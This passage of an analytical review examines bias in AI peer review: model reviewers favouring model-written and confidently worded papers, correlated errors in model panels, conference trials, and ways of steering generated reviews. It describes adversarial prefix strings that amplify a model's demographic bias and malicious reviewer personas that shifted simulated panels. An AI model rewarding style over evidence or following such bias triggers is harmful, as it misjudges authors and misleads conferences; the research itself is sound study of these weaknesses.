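Li and colleagues used the same simulation to compare human-written and model-written papers. They took 100 ICLR submissions on ten topics and had two DeepSeek models write a paper from each one's keywords. The models predicted their experimental results instead of running experiments, and Li and colleagues capped the claimed improvements at those in the matching human paper. Three newer models then reviewed both sets.

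| Reviewer | Average score: human / model paper | Accepted: human / model paper | Higher score in a pair: human / model paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 5.44 / 5.77 | 47% / 56% | 19% / 47% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.69 / 5.86 | 49% / 71% | 19% / 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.65 / 5.79 | 47% / 71% | 29% / 43% |

As a check, 13 people with graduate training in computer science judged the 15 pairs in which the model-written paper had the largest lead. Two people judged each pair, without knowing who wrote which paper. They preferred the human-written paper in 17 of the 30 judgments and the model-written one in 10. This suggests that people didn't share the models' strong preference in these pairs. It doesn't show that people generally prefer human-written papers, because a 17-to-10 split could easily be chance and these pairs were the most extreme.

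The papers in a pair also differed in their ideas and results, so writing style may not explain the gap. In a second test that isolates style better, Li and colleagues had a model rewrite parts of human-written papers while keeping the content. The average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94 when the model had rewritten 40% of the text. But human reviewers might also have preferred the polished versions, and records from real conferences raise doubts about whether models favour model-written papers there.

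Length is unlikely to be the reason, since the model-written papers were shorter and models tend to reward length. *MMReview* (2025), a benchmark for generated reviews, found that models gave longer papers higher scores in a way that didn't match human judgments. According to Vasu and colleagues, *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?* (2026) found that text length and complex language were more closely related to ChatGPT's scores than to experts' scores in many fields. This bias may not be entirely new, since models could have amplified a weak human preference for long, complex papers.

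### Effects that nobody has compared with human reviewing

Confident wording had the strongest effect of any style feature in these experiments. Vasu and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 rewrite each of their 504 papers twice, once confidently and once cautiously, without changing the evidence or the scope of the claims. Six models then reviewed both versions.

| Reviewer | Higher score: confident / cautious | Accepted only in this version: confident / cautious |
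|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% / 8% | 5.6% / 1.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% / 6% | 21.0% / 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% / 27% | 15.1% / 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 52% / 9% | 0.2% / 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% / 10% | 0.2% / 0.0% |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% / 19% | 19.6% / 7.9% |

Gemma and Qwen also gave the confident version higher scores, but they scored nearly every paper above the acceptance threshold, so the wording almost never changed their decisions.

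The effect comes mostly from lower scores for cautious wording. The cautious versions contained 13.6 hedges (words such as "may" or "appears") per 1,000 words, compared with 1.5 in the original papers and 0.8 in the confident versions. All six models scored the cautious versions below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma scored the confident versions significantly above the originals. Few real papers hedge as much as the cautious versions did, so the effect on ordinary submissions is probably smaller.

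A human reviewer might react the same way, and with some reason, because saying that a method "may improve" accuracy is normally a weaker claim than saying that it "improves" accuracy. Vasu and colleagues cite research in which people found confidently worded scientific claims more credible, but they didn't have people review the two versions. Native and non-native writers also express certainty differently, so a penalty for hedging could still disadvantage some non-native authors.

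The evidence on titles is weaker. *TitleTrap* (Du, 2025) used 100 abstracts written by GPT-4o-mini and gave each one a branded title with a colon, such as "VisionNet: A Comprehensive Architecture for Visual Recognition", a plain descriptive title and a title phrased as a question. GPT-4o and Claude scored the titles and chose the best. When they also saw the abstract, GPT-4o chose the branded title 99% of the time and Claude always did. When they saw only the titles, GPT-4o chose it 66% of the time and Claude 73%.

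This doesn't show that a branded title would improve a paper's review. The models had to pick one of three titles shown side by side, whereas a reviewer sees a single title and judges the whole paper. The branded title also appears to have always been option A, and models can favour an option because of its position. Du ran each test once and had no human reviewers for comparison.

Research on human readers doesn't fill this gap, because it mostly counts citations. *Artificial intelligence technologies to support research assessment* (2022) reports that papers with colons in their titles were cited more in some studies and less in two small biomedical ones. *Pot, kettle* (2020) reports that papers with a question in the title are cited less. It also cites evidence that medical papers with clichés in their titles are more likely to be rejected, which is closer to peer review but concerns a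 different feature.

Changes to a paper's presentation can raise its score from AI reviewers even when the methods and results stay the same. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026) describes an experiment on more than 500 preprints in which researchers revised only the abstracts, contribution statements and discussions, and the scores rose. Clearer writing may deserve a slightly higher score, so it is hard to tell how much of the rise is bias without human scores for both versions.

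No experiment seems to have isolated the effect of research topics tied to particular countries. Thelwall cites a study in which models scored articles from their titles and abstracts alone and tended to give higher scores to those with authors from large Western countries. The models could have reacted to the topic, to a country's name in the title or to real differences in quality. Human readers may have a similar preference, since *Pot, kettle* also reports fewer citations for articles with a country in the title. An audit could change only a study's location, for example from Ghana to Germany, and have both people and models review each version. It would need topics for which location doesn't affect a paper's merit, which rules out most studies of malaria, for instance.

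## Meta-reviews, panels and final decisions: experiments and conference data

A single review rarely decides whether a conference accepts a paper. An area chair reads several reviews, and often a discussion between the reviewers, before recommending a decision. The other reviews may outweigh a biased one, but bias can still affect the outcome if all the reviewers share it or if the area chair relies too heavily on the biased review.

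### What gets into a meta-review

Chen, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Social Psychology and LLM Reasoning*, looked for anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever one reads first. They took 50 papers from PeerSum, a collection of ICLR and NeurIPS reviews, and modelled the final decision as a function of the reviewers' scores:

P(accept) = S(ξ₁s₁ + ξ₂s₂ + … + ξₙsₙ)

Here s₁ is the first reviewer's score, and S is a curve that turns any number into a probability. The anchoring coefficient ξ₁, which is the weight of the first score, was 0.255 when GPT-4o decided on the papers and 0.193 when the original human committees did.

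Chen and colleagues plot weights for five reviewers. If those weights add up to 1, an equal share would be 0.2, close to the weight the first reviewer gets with a human committee. A first reviewer who takes one point off a paper would then lower the weighted score by 0.193 points with a human committee and by 0.255 with GPT-4o, about a third more.

This is weak evidence that GPT-4o amplifies anchoring. Fifty papers are few for estimating five weights, so the difference could be due to chance. Human area chairs may also have read the reviews in a different order from the dataset's, in which case the human figure doesn't measure anchoring. A more direct test would give a model the same reviews in several orders and count how often its decision changes.

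If the reviews come in random order, anchoring makes decisions less reliable but doesn't favour any group of authors. It would become a bias if the first review differed systematically from the rest. For example, if a conference always placed an AI model's review first, that model's preferences would get extra weight on every paper. Shuffling the reviews would prevent this.

A meta-review can also leave out what a minority of reviewers thought. Chen and colleagues tried to measure this with a "conformity coefficient":

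κ = papers where the reviewers' majority matched both the model's decision and the real one ÷ papers where the majority matched the model's decision

They report coefficients of 0.125 for GPT-3.5, 0.25 for the small model Qwen2.5-7B and 1.00 for humans, and they interpret low values as giving in to the majority. But the human value has to be 1 however the committee treated minority views, because the human decision is the real decision. A model that always copied the majority would also score high. If the majority matched the real decision on 80 of 100 papers, it would score 0.8, far above the two models in the experiment. The coefficient therefore can't show whether models suppress minority opinions.

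Leaving a minority view out of a summary could make a decision more or less fair. Suppose three of four reviewers dismiss a paper because its topic is unfashionable, and the fourth explains why the result matters. A summary without the fourth review omits the best argument against the others' prejudice. If only one reviewer is prejudiced, leaving out that review helps the authors. Researchers testing for bias would have to list the points in the original reviews and check whether summaries drop minority points more often for one group's papers than for another's. AAAI has a practical reason to run this test because it plans to give senior committee members AI-written summaries of reviewers' discussions.

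### Why a panel of models keeps a shared bias

Using several models might seem safer than using one. Averaging does help with random errors. Suppose each model's score is the paper's true quality, plus a bias b that all the models share, plus noise. The noise averages zero, has variance σ² and is independent from one model to the next. When n models' scores are averaged, positive and negative noise partly cancel, and the variance falls to σ²/n. Every score contains the same b, so the average contains it too. The expected squared error of the average is

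b² + σ²/n

Adding models shrinks only the second term. In this invented example, σ is 1 and every model scores papers from well-known universities correctly but scores papers from little-known universities 0.2 points too low. The last column compares two equally good papers, one from each group.

| Models in the panel | Error from noise (σ²/n) | Error from bias (b²) | How often the well-known university's paper scores higher |
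|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 56% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 61% |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 66% |
| 32 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 79% |

The average gap is 0.2 points in every row. With one model, noise often outweighs the gap, and the paper from the little-known university wins 44% of the time. With 32 models, little noise remains, so the bias decides most comparisons between equally good papers. A larger panel can be more accurate overall and still disadvantage the same group more consistently.

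Real models also share much of their apparently random scoring error. Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, tested panels of up to eight models from different families on 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences held between 2021 and 2025. Individually, the models agreed with human reviewers about as well as human reviewers agreed with each other. But all eight together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and the models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as human reviewers' errors.

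A standard formula shows how correlation limits a panel. If every pair of models has errors with correlation ρ, then n models are worth

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, eight models are worth 2.6, and no number of models is worth more than 3.3. The figure from Mueller and colleagues isn't directly comparable, because it counts human reviewers, whose errors are also somewhat correlated.

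Studies of other tasks have found similar limits. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) cites a finding that nine leading models acting as judges provide only about two votes' worth of independent information. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* covers more than 350 models and reports that, in one dataset, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Using models from several companies may therefore add less variety than a conference expects.

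Part of the correlation between the models' errors could come from the human scores used as the answer key. If the human reviewers were too harsh on a paper, every model that judged it correctly would seem to make the same mistake. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this in a numerical estimation task and found that mistakes in the answer key explained little of the shared error. Review scores are a much less reliable key. According to *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026), the scores of two confident reviewers of the same ICLR paper had a correlation of only 0.20 in 2025. However, an unreliable key would also make human reviewers' errors look correlated, so it probably doesn't explain why the models' errors were so much more correlated than theirs.

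These correlations are a poor measure of social bias. If half of the papers in the invented example came from each group, the 0.2-point bias alone would produce a correlation of only about 0.01 between two models' errors. Models with highly correlated errors must share much more than this bias, such as a habit of overlooking the same flaws. A panel whose errors hardly correlate could still have the full 0.2-point bias.

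Newer models are better individual reviewers, but they are not necessarily independent of one another. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) tested how well one reviewer's judgment predicts the average score of two others. On 99 papers, the correlation was 0.44 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.23 for a single human. On another set of 119 papers, it was 0.31 for GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.32 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.14 for a single human.

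Those results used percentiles, which are a model's estimates of how a paper ranks among others. On ICLR 2026 papers, the two GPT models' ordinary ratings separated accepted from rejected papers no better than chance, but their percentiles did so moderately well. An audit of ratings alone could therefore miss a bias that would appear if a conference asked the same model for percentiles.

### Discussion and the final decision

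Human reviewers can correct one another because they notice different things. Mueller and colleagues found that the eight models' combined reviews missed 33 to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) points out that this measure gives no credit for problems that only the models noticed. The models may therefore not have found fewer real flaws overall, but a conference relying on them would lose many points that people currently raise. *Position*, which argues against using current AI systems to produce reviews, compared AI and human reviews for ICLR 2026 and also found that the AI reviewers agreed with one another excessively.

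When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ones, according to Newsroom America. Something similar can happen when human reviewers discuss their ratings. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* cites a study of grant reviewing in which members of the same panel agreed more after discussion, while different panels agreed less. At NeurIPS 2021, two committees reviewed the same papers separately. The correlation between their average scores was 0.575 at first and 0.586 at the end, so discussion hardly brought the committees closer to each other.

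Mueller and colleagues also had models act as area chairs. Newsroom America reports that all nine models disagreed with the conference's actual decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they read the original human reviews. Some of this difference is expected, because the conference had based its decisions on those same human reviews. Still, a program chair who saw nine models agree would probably feel confident in the result, even though the conference had decided differently on these papers.

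The six remedies tested included using more varied models, pointing out missed weaknesses and discouraging conformity. None both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores, though some may have achieved one at the expense of the other.

The panel experiments didn't vary the authors' identities. Howell and colleagues did, but their model acted as an editor deciding whether to send a paper out for review, and had no reviews to read. An experiment could change the author's university in what the reviewing models see, pass their reviews to a model acting as area chair, and measure the gap between universities at each stage. If the area chair never saw the university, any gap in its decisions would have to come through the reviews.

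### Reviews written with AI help at real conferences

Reviews can be correlated even if a conference doesn't set up an AI panel. *Fighting Fire with Fire* warns that reviewers who privately consult similar models will make similar errors, and an editor who believes the reviews are independent can't easily notice this.

Reviews have changed since large language models became available. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 188,000 ICLR and NeurIPS reviews from 2016 to 2025. Recent reviews contain more summary and more comments on surface clarity, and less about originality and replicability. These differences were larger between reviews with and without signs of AI help than between recent and earlier reviews. This fits the earlier finding that models rarely criticise a paper's novelty, although reviewers who use AI may also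 differ from other reviewers in expertise or effort.

In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) studied whether AI-assisted reviews are more favorable to AI-assisted papers. They collected more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. They used word frequencies to estimate how much of each text a model had written, and counted a text as AI-assisted if the estimate exceeded 15%. The average ratings for ICLR 2024 and 2025 were as follows.

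| | Other reviews | AI-assisted reviews | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other papers | 5.12 | 5.37 | +0.25 |
| AI-assisted papers | 4.15 | 4.78 | +0.63 |

AI-assisted reviews gave higher scores than other reviews to papers written with and without AI assistance, but the gap was 0.38 points larger for AI-assisted papers. Adjusting for research area barely changed this result. The pattern resembles the favouritism that Li and colleagues found in their LLM-REVal simulation.

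Sharma and colleagues then compared the two ratings of the same paper, using only the 10,945 papers that had received both kinds of review. The extra leniency fell to 0.10 points, which was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.058). They also sorted papers into four quality levels by the score of one human review, which they left out of the comparison. The differences between AI-assisted and other papers were not significant at any level.

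They attribute this to AI-assisted reviews being lenient towards weak papers, whether or not AI helped write them. For papers with a quality score of 3 or less, these reviews gave about 0.4 to 0.5 points more than human reviews, and the difference disappeared for good papers. AI-assisted papers were also more common among the weak ones, making up 6.2% of the lowest quality level and 2.2% of the highest. AI-assisted papers therefore benefited from the leniency more often.

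This doesn't rule out favouritism. A separate regression for each quality level still showed significant extra kindness of about 0.5 points for middling papers. The comparison within papers is more convincing because it holds the paper fixed, but each of the two middle levels contained fewer than 70 AI-assisted papers, too few to detect a small effect. One human score is also a rough measure of a paper's quality.

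The same problem can affect studies of social bias. As an invented example, suppose AI-assisted reviews raise the scores of weak papers by half a point and leave those of strong papers unchanged, regardless of the author. If 40% of one group's papers are weak and 20% of another's, the first group gains 0.2 points on average and the second gains 0.1. The disparity difference would make AI help appear to favour the first group, although no reviewer treated the two groups differently. Comparing papers of similar quality would avoid this mistake.

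Sharma and colleagues also had GPT-4o write whole reviews. Almost all its ratings were between 6 and 7, whatever the paper's quality. Human reviewers who used AI still distinguished good papers from bad ones, though less sharply than other reviewers. They may have lowered the model's suggested scores, or used the model only to write up opinions they already held.

### AI help in meta-reviews

By 2025, 49% of ICLR meta-reviews showed signs of substantial AI help. Sharma and colleagues modelled the chance of acceptance from the average review score, the disagreement between reviewers, the research area and whether the meta-review was AI-assisted. AI assistance added 0.214 to the log odds of acceptance, which would raise a 50% chance to about 55%.

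The estimate is less certain than the ±0.01 margin of error that Sharma and colleagues report. About 16,000 papers went through ICLR in those two years, far too few for a model of this kind to be that precise. Even in the best case, the margin would be about ±0.06. The result also doesn't show that AI help caused the extra acceptances. An area chair may decide to accept a paper and then ask a model to write a meta-review that fits the decision, or area chairs who use AI may be more lenient to begin with.

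Meta-reviews written entirely by a model leaned toward rejection instead. GPT-4o read the reviews of 230 ICLR 2025 papers and recommended accepting 44 (19.1%), while the conference had accepted 107 (46.5%). The conference had accepted all 44 of GPT-4o's choices, so the model's only mistakes were rejecting papers that people had accepted. This suggests that area chairs with AI help weren't just copying the model's verdict.

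The same model was therefore too lenient as a reviewer and too strict as an area chair. A test of its reviews wouldn't have predicted how it makes decisions, and a test for bias in its reviews may not predict bias in its decisions. A stricter standard could also affect groups differently, even if the model applies it equally to every author. If one group has more borderline papers, that group will lose more acceptances when the model rejects most of them.

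Russo, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) examined papers near the acceptance threshold, where a small change in one score can alter the decision. They matched papers that had received an AI-assisted review with similar papers that hadn't. Those with an AI-assisted review were 4.9 percentage points more likely to be accepted (p = 0.024), or about one extra acceptance for every 20 borderline papers. Matching can't remove differences that the researchers didn't measure, but the result fits the leniency that Sharma and colleagues found.

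If AI-assisted reviews are spread randomly across papers, this effect favours no group. If they are more common in some research areas, authors in those areas will benefit more often. Sharma and colleagues adjusted for research area for a similar reason, but neither result is broken down by who the authors were.

### Randomised trials at ICLR and ICML

Conferences can avoid problems with matching by assigning AI help at random. At ICLR 2025, Thakkar and colleagues ran a randomized trial covering more than 20,000 reviews, in which a language model gave reviewers feedback on their reviews. Dudík and colleagues report that 27% of the reviewers who received feedback revised their reviews. The revised reviews were longer, and evaluators who didn't know which version they were reading found them more informative. The model commented on the reviews rather than judging the papers, but it could still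 have changed reviewers' opinions unevenly, for example by challenging harsh reviews more often than kind ones.

ICML 2026 used random assignment to compare its two policies, the full ban on AI and the permissive policy that allowed limited help. For 16,877 papers, the authors had agreed to accept either policy. The organisers randomly assigned 10% of those papers to the ban and the rest to the permissive policy.

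The conference accepted 27.0% of the papers under the ban and 26.5% of the others. Papers under the ban scored 3.31 on average and the others 3.32, on a scale from 1 to 6. The organisers also randomly assigned some reviewers to a policy and compared their reviews of the same 940 papers. The average scores differed by 0.002 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.067 to 0.071. Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5 to 7% longer.

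These results show that the choice of policy had little effect on average, but many reviewers broke the rules, so the results don't show that AI use itself has no effect. In the survey after the review process, some reviewers under the ban admitted to using AI, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted to a forbidden use, such as asking a model to assess the paper. A detector classified 48.2% of reviews as human-written among reviewers randomly assigned to the ban, compared with 35.4% among those assigned to the permissive policy.

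If the detector is right, the policy changed whether AI contributed to the text of only about 13 in every 100 reviews, so averaging over all reviews would heavily dilute any effect on those 13. If the policy affected scores only through those reviews, AI involvement could have moved each of their scores by about half a point in either direction, which matters on a six-point scale, and the average effect would still be within the confidence interval.

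The gap in AI use is larger in the survey, where 91.5% of reviewers under the permissive policy reported some use, compared with 22.5% under the ban. Based on that gap, using AI could have moved scores by only about 0.1 points on average. But most of this use was for polishing text or understanding papers, so the trial is better evidence that such help has little effect on scores than that a model's judgments have little effect.

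The ICML result is also compatible with the 4.9-point effect Russo and colleagues found. Their figure applies only to borderline papers that received an AI-assisted review, while the ICML result is an average over all papers. ICML's policies also changed AI use only partly, and the difference in its acceptance rates has a margin of error of about two percentage points.

### No results by author group

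AI help could affect groups differently even if its average effect were precisely estimated at zero. If it raised one group's acceptance rate by two percentage points and lowered that of an equally large group by two, the overall rate would stay the same. Dudík and colleagues don't report the ICML results by the authors' gender, country or university, and neither do the available accounts of the other conference studies in this section, so none of these reports can show whether a social bias reached the final decisions.

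The comparison by King and Worthington doesn't answer the question either, though the AI reviews did well on quality. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, reports that former journal editors preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments, and that the AI reviews made about a third as many incorrect claims as the human ones. King and Worthington mention favouritism based on institution, seniority and fame as a known concern about AI reviewers, but their main comparison couldn't test for it because it used only anonymous papers.

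They also ran a version in which the model searched the web, on average 12.4 times per review. A search could have led the model to a public draft that named the authors. A first check would be to compare reviews of papers whose authors were easy to find with reviews of the rest. That comparison wouldn't show whether bias affected decisions, because the reviews were meant to help authors improve their drafts, and no journal used them to accept or reject a paper.

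Splitting results by author group is feasible. Sahakyan and AlShebli (2025) compared the tone of more than 80,000 reviews from two journals by the authors' gender, race and institution. In their study of ICLR 2026, Zhao, Chen and colleagues compared human scores by the standing of the authors' institutions. A conference could combine this analysis with a record of which reviews had AI help.

ICML's random assignment would make the comparison simpler. The organisers could calculate the gap in acceptance rates between two groups of authors under each policy and subtract one gap from the other:

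effect on the gap = (gap under the permissive policy) − (gap under the ban)

Differences in paper quality between the groups would be about the same under both policies, so they would mostly cancel out. But even with two groups of equal size, the result would have a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points, because the ban covered only 1,686 of the randomised papers. In *Justice in Judgment*, the university's prestige changed decisions by 2.4 to 7.1 points when the models saw it on every paper. Any effect at ICML would probably be smaller, because ICML hides authors' names and its policies only partly changed AI use. Detecting it would require a larger group of papers under the ban or data pooled from several conferences.

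## Ways to control generated text, and how they can tilt a review

In most of the experiments so far, researchers did not specify the tone or verdict of the model's reviews. A reviewer, developer or conference can set these using controllable text generation, whose methods range from a one-line instruction to changes in the model's internal numbers while it runs. A setting can make reviews less fair if it affects some papers more than others.

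### Instructions and personas

The simplest method is to describe the desired review in the prompt. The user can list the points it should cover or give the model a persona, which is a description of the reviewer it should imitate. For example, *AgentReview* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) told a model that it was an irresponsible reviewer who works hastily and overlooks critical details. Prompting doesn't change the model, so it works only as well as the model has already been trained to follow instructions.

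A developer can also break the task into many small questions. *TreeReview* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) has Gemini 2.0 Flash divide the review of a paper into up to five broad questions. The model divides each of those into up to four narrower questions, and each of those into up to three more, for 60 at most at the lowest level. It answers each of the most specific questions from the three most relevant passages of the paper. It then combines the answers level by level, asking follow-up questions where they fall short, and writes the final review using the full paper. On 80 conference papers, a newer Gemini model rated these reviews as more specific and comprehensive than those from the other methods tested.

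The model writes its first set of questions from the title, abstract and table of contents alone, so the way authors present their work can affect those questions, but their names can't. Cautious wording lowered scores in the experiment by Vasu and colleagues, and a cautious abstract might also prompt more sceptical questions here.

### Control codes learned in training

A control code is a label that developers put in front of the input during training so that the model learns which kind of text should follow. *MReD* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) applied this to meta-reviews. Annotators sorted the 45,929 sentences of 7,089 ICLR meta-reviews into nine types, such as "abstract" (a summary of the paper), "strength", "weakness" and "decision". The team then trained BART to write each meta-review from the paper's reviews, with the sequence of sentence types in front of them. A user can enter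 "abstract | weakness | decision" and get a meta-review with that structure.

Three judges checked 100 test cases. On a scale from 0 to 1, the match with the desired structure rose from 0.30 without control to 0.71 with a label for every sentence. The score for reaching the right decision also rose, from 0.69 to 0.83. Shen and colleagues suggest that a better structure helps the model decide. But they took the label sequences from the real meta-reviews, and meta-reviews of rejected papers contain more sentences about weaknesses, so the labels may have revealed the decision.

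*REVIEWER2* guides reviews with whole questions instead of labels. Human reviews don't come with the questions they answer, so Gao, Brantley and Joachims (2024) had a Llama model read each review and write a prompt that would have produced it. They used these prompts to train one model to write questions and another to write reviews. A version trained without prompts wrote reviews that were about equally similar to all the human reviews of a paper. With a prompt derived from one human review, the review model matched a single reviewer more closely. The prompts make reviews more specific and varied, but they could also make the model reproduce an individual reviewer's prejudices more faithfully.

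### Guidance while the model chooses words

Another group of methods leaves the trained model alone and changes how a program picks words from its probabilities. The basic formula is

P(text | condition) ∝ P(text) · P(condition | text)^γ

P(text) is the probability that the model would write a given text without control. P(condition | text) is the probability that the text meets the condition, for example that a reader would call it critical. A separate classifier usually estimates this second probability. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the program rescales the results to add up to 1.

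The exponent γ sets how strongly the condition affects the text. At 0, the condition has no effect. At 1, the formula is Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability given new information. Higher values push the text further towards the condition, and negative values push it away.

In an invented example, a model writes a critical review 10% of the time and a mild one 90% of the time. The classifier gives the condition "critical" a probability of 0.8 for critical reviews and 0.2 for mild ones. The control multiplies the odds of a critical review by (0.8 ÷ 0.2)^γ, or 4^γ. The share of critical reviews rises to 31% when γ is 1, 64% when it is 2 and 88% when it is 3.

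No program can score every possible review, so programs apply the formula in steps, usually to the next fragment of text. *Towards Controllable Biases in Language Generation* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2020) mentions an earlier system that controlled the style of poems by reweighting words in this way. *SentBS* (2022) works on whole sentences and uses the meta-reviews from MReD. Because the program works in steps, the classifier has to judge unfinished text, and it may favour words that signal criticism before the review has given any reason for it.

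### Rewards and activation steering

Reinforcement learning builds the preference into the model. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the ideal result is

P(text after training) ∝ P(text before training) · e^(reward/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. This has the same form as the previous formula. If the reward is the logarithm of P(condition | text), the two are identical, with γ equal to 1/β. The practical difference is that a user can set γ back to 0 at any time, while undoing a reward means retraining the model or returning to an earlier version.

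In REMOR, developers can adjust nine reward weights. Taechoyotin and Acuna trained one version with equal weights and another with weights fitted to people's choices between pairs of reviews. The fitted weights, which total nine, were 8.67 for overlap with the manuscript's wording, 0.16 for suggestions, 0.11 for comments on importance and 0.01 for each of the other six features. The overlap weight is large partly because the overlap score stays near 0.1 even in a good review, but overlap still dominated the reward. The version with fitted weights produced long, repetitive reviews, and Taechoyotin and Acuna preferred the equal-weight version's reviews.

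Activation steering changes the numbers that the model computes while it reads and writes. A developer can record these numbers for a set of critical reviews and a set of favourable ones, average each set and subtract one average from the other. The result, v, is a direction that represents "critical" inside the model. While the model writes, a program adds some of it:

h′ = h + αv

Here h stands for the model's numbers at one stage of its computation, and α controls the strength, much as γ does. If most of the critical reviews concerned theory papers, v would also partly represent "theory", and steering with it could change what the model writes about as well as its tone. The structure and style controls in the survey by Wu and colleagues instead use question trees, a graph of the paper's passages and, in one case, a system built for product reviews.

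### Labels that carry the reviewers' bias

Any control needs examples of what "critical" or "strong" means, and in peer review those examples come mostly from human reviews. The MReD annotators agreed well about which sentences describe a weakness. But they labelled only each sentence's function and did not judge whether the paper deserved the criticism.

A small bias in a classifier can create a gap between groups in a model that had none. In the invented example, the classifier favoured critical reviews over mild ones by 4 to 1. Suppose that ratio holds for group A's papers but is 5 to 1 for group B's, because reviewers used blunter language about group B's topics and the classifier learned to associate those topics with criticism.

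| γ | Critical reviews, group A | Critical reviews, group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 0 points |
| 1 | 31% | 36% | 5 points |
| 2 | 64% | 74% | 10 points |
| 3 | 88% | 93% | 6 points |

The model treats both groups alike until someone turns the control on. The gap between them is largest at a medium setting and shrinks again when nearly every review is critical, so testing at only one setting could be misleading.

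In REVIEWER2, bias could enter through the questions. If human reviewers challenge the novelty of papers on unfashionable topics more often, the question model will learn to ask about novelty on those papers. The review model might then answer every question fairly and still write more criticism of one group's work. Comparing the reviews would show the gap, but a developer would also have to compare the questions to find its source.

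### One method that creates bias or reduces it

Sheng and colleagues showed with older models that the same technique can work in both directions. An automated search found a short string of text to put in front of a prompt, and the team changed only the goal of the search. For two groups of people, A and B, the two goals were roughly

create a bias: (negative about A + positive about B) − (positive about A + negative about B)

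reduce a bias: (neutral or positive about A and B) − (negative about A and B)

Each term measures how likely the model is to produce example texts of that kind, and the search looks for the string that maximizes the total. Strings found for the first goal could strengthen GPT-2's existing biases by gender, race and sexual orientation, or reverse their direction. Strings found for the second goal narrowed the gaps. Human judges rated a sample of the texts and found similar patterns.

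The team also tried the second goal on DialoGPT, an early chatbot. Without the string, its answers portrayed people with typically Black names less favourably (an average score of 0.30) than people with typically White names (0.37). With the string, the scores rose to 0.53 and 0.52, and the improvement held for names the search had not used. The original gap is less certain than Sheng and colleagues report. Random regroupings of the names produced gaps with a standard deviation of 0.03, so the 0.07 gap is still unlikely to be due to chance, but its z-score is about 2.3, not the 22.7 they give.

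The string closed the gap partly by making the chatbot more positive about everyone. Strings could also change what the text was about. One that made GPT-2 more negative about Black people led to more text about international relations, and another that favoured Black people over White people led to text about games. Controls on reviews could have similar side effects. In MReD, meta-reviews longer than 150 words generally contain a larger share of weaknesses and suggestions, so a model trained on MReD might become more critical when a user asks only for more detail.

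### Simulated reviewers with a disposition

Jin and colleagues tested personas in a simulated conference. A 2023 version of GPT-4 played the reviewers, authors and area chairs for 523 real ICLR submissions. Three reviewers assessed each paper, read the authors' reply and discussed it, and the area chairs accepted about 32% of the papers. With three neutral reviewers, the average final score was 5.11 out of 10. The team then replaced one of them with a reviewer who had a particular disposition, and counted how many decisions changed.

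| Disposition of one reviewer | Average final score | Decisions that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 5.10 | 13.4% |
| Responsible | 5.03 | 27.2% |
| Knowledgeable | 5.05 | 32.1% |
| Unknowledgeable | 4.99 | 30.2% |
| Irresponsible | 4.82 | 31.0% |
| Malicious | 4.37 | 37.1% |

The abstract attributes the 37.1% of decisions that changed to reviewers' biases, but most of the changes probably have another cause. A knowledgeable reviewer, who should if anything improve decisions, changed nearly as many. Accepting 32% of the papers at random, twice, would give different decisions on about 44% of all the papers. The neutral reviewers gave most papers a score between 5 and 5.25, so even a slight change in scores could reorder many papers.

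The scores are better evidence that the malicious persona worked. The malicious reviewers gave papers an average score of 3.25 after the discussion. The two neutral reviewers alongside them lowered their scores by 0.14 points, whereas scores rose by 0.06 when all the reviewers were neutral. A hostile instruction to one simulated reviewer therefore seems to have influenced the others slightly.

Every paper had one malicious reviewer and the acceptance rate was fixed, so taking the same number of points off each paper would have left the ranking and the decisions unchanged. Decisions did change, so the malicious reviewers must have been harsher on some papers than on others. Jin and colleagues don't break this down by topic or author, so it isn't clear whether any group lost more.

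The persona also changed the kind of criticism. Lack of novelty made up 10.4% of the malicious reviewers' reasons for rejection and 3.69% of the benign reviewers'. Shin and colleagues found that models rarely criticise novelty by default. A hostile persona apparently makes this criticism more common. It suits an unfair reviewer because it is vague and hard for authors to disprove.

In another test, the prompt described some papers' authors as renowned. When all three reviewers saw this label on 10% of the papers, 27.7% of decisions changed. If that figure covers all the papers, the label can't have caused every change directly. It could change decisions on at most 10% of the papers, and each paper that gained a place would push out one other, for a total of at most 20%. The effect was much stronger for papers the real conference had rejected than for those it had accepted, which fits the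 idea that status matters more when a paper's merit is in doubt. Jin and colleagues didn't compare their simulated decisions with real ones, so these effect sizes don't carry over to an actual conference.

### When the verdict comes first

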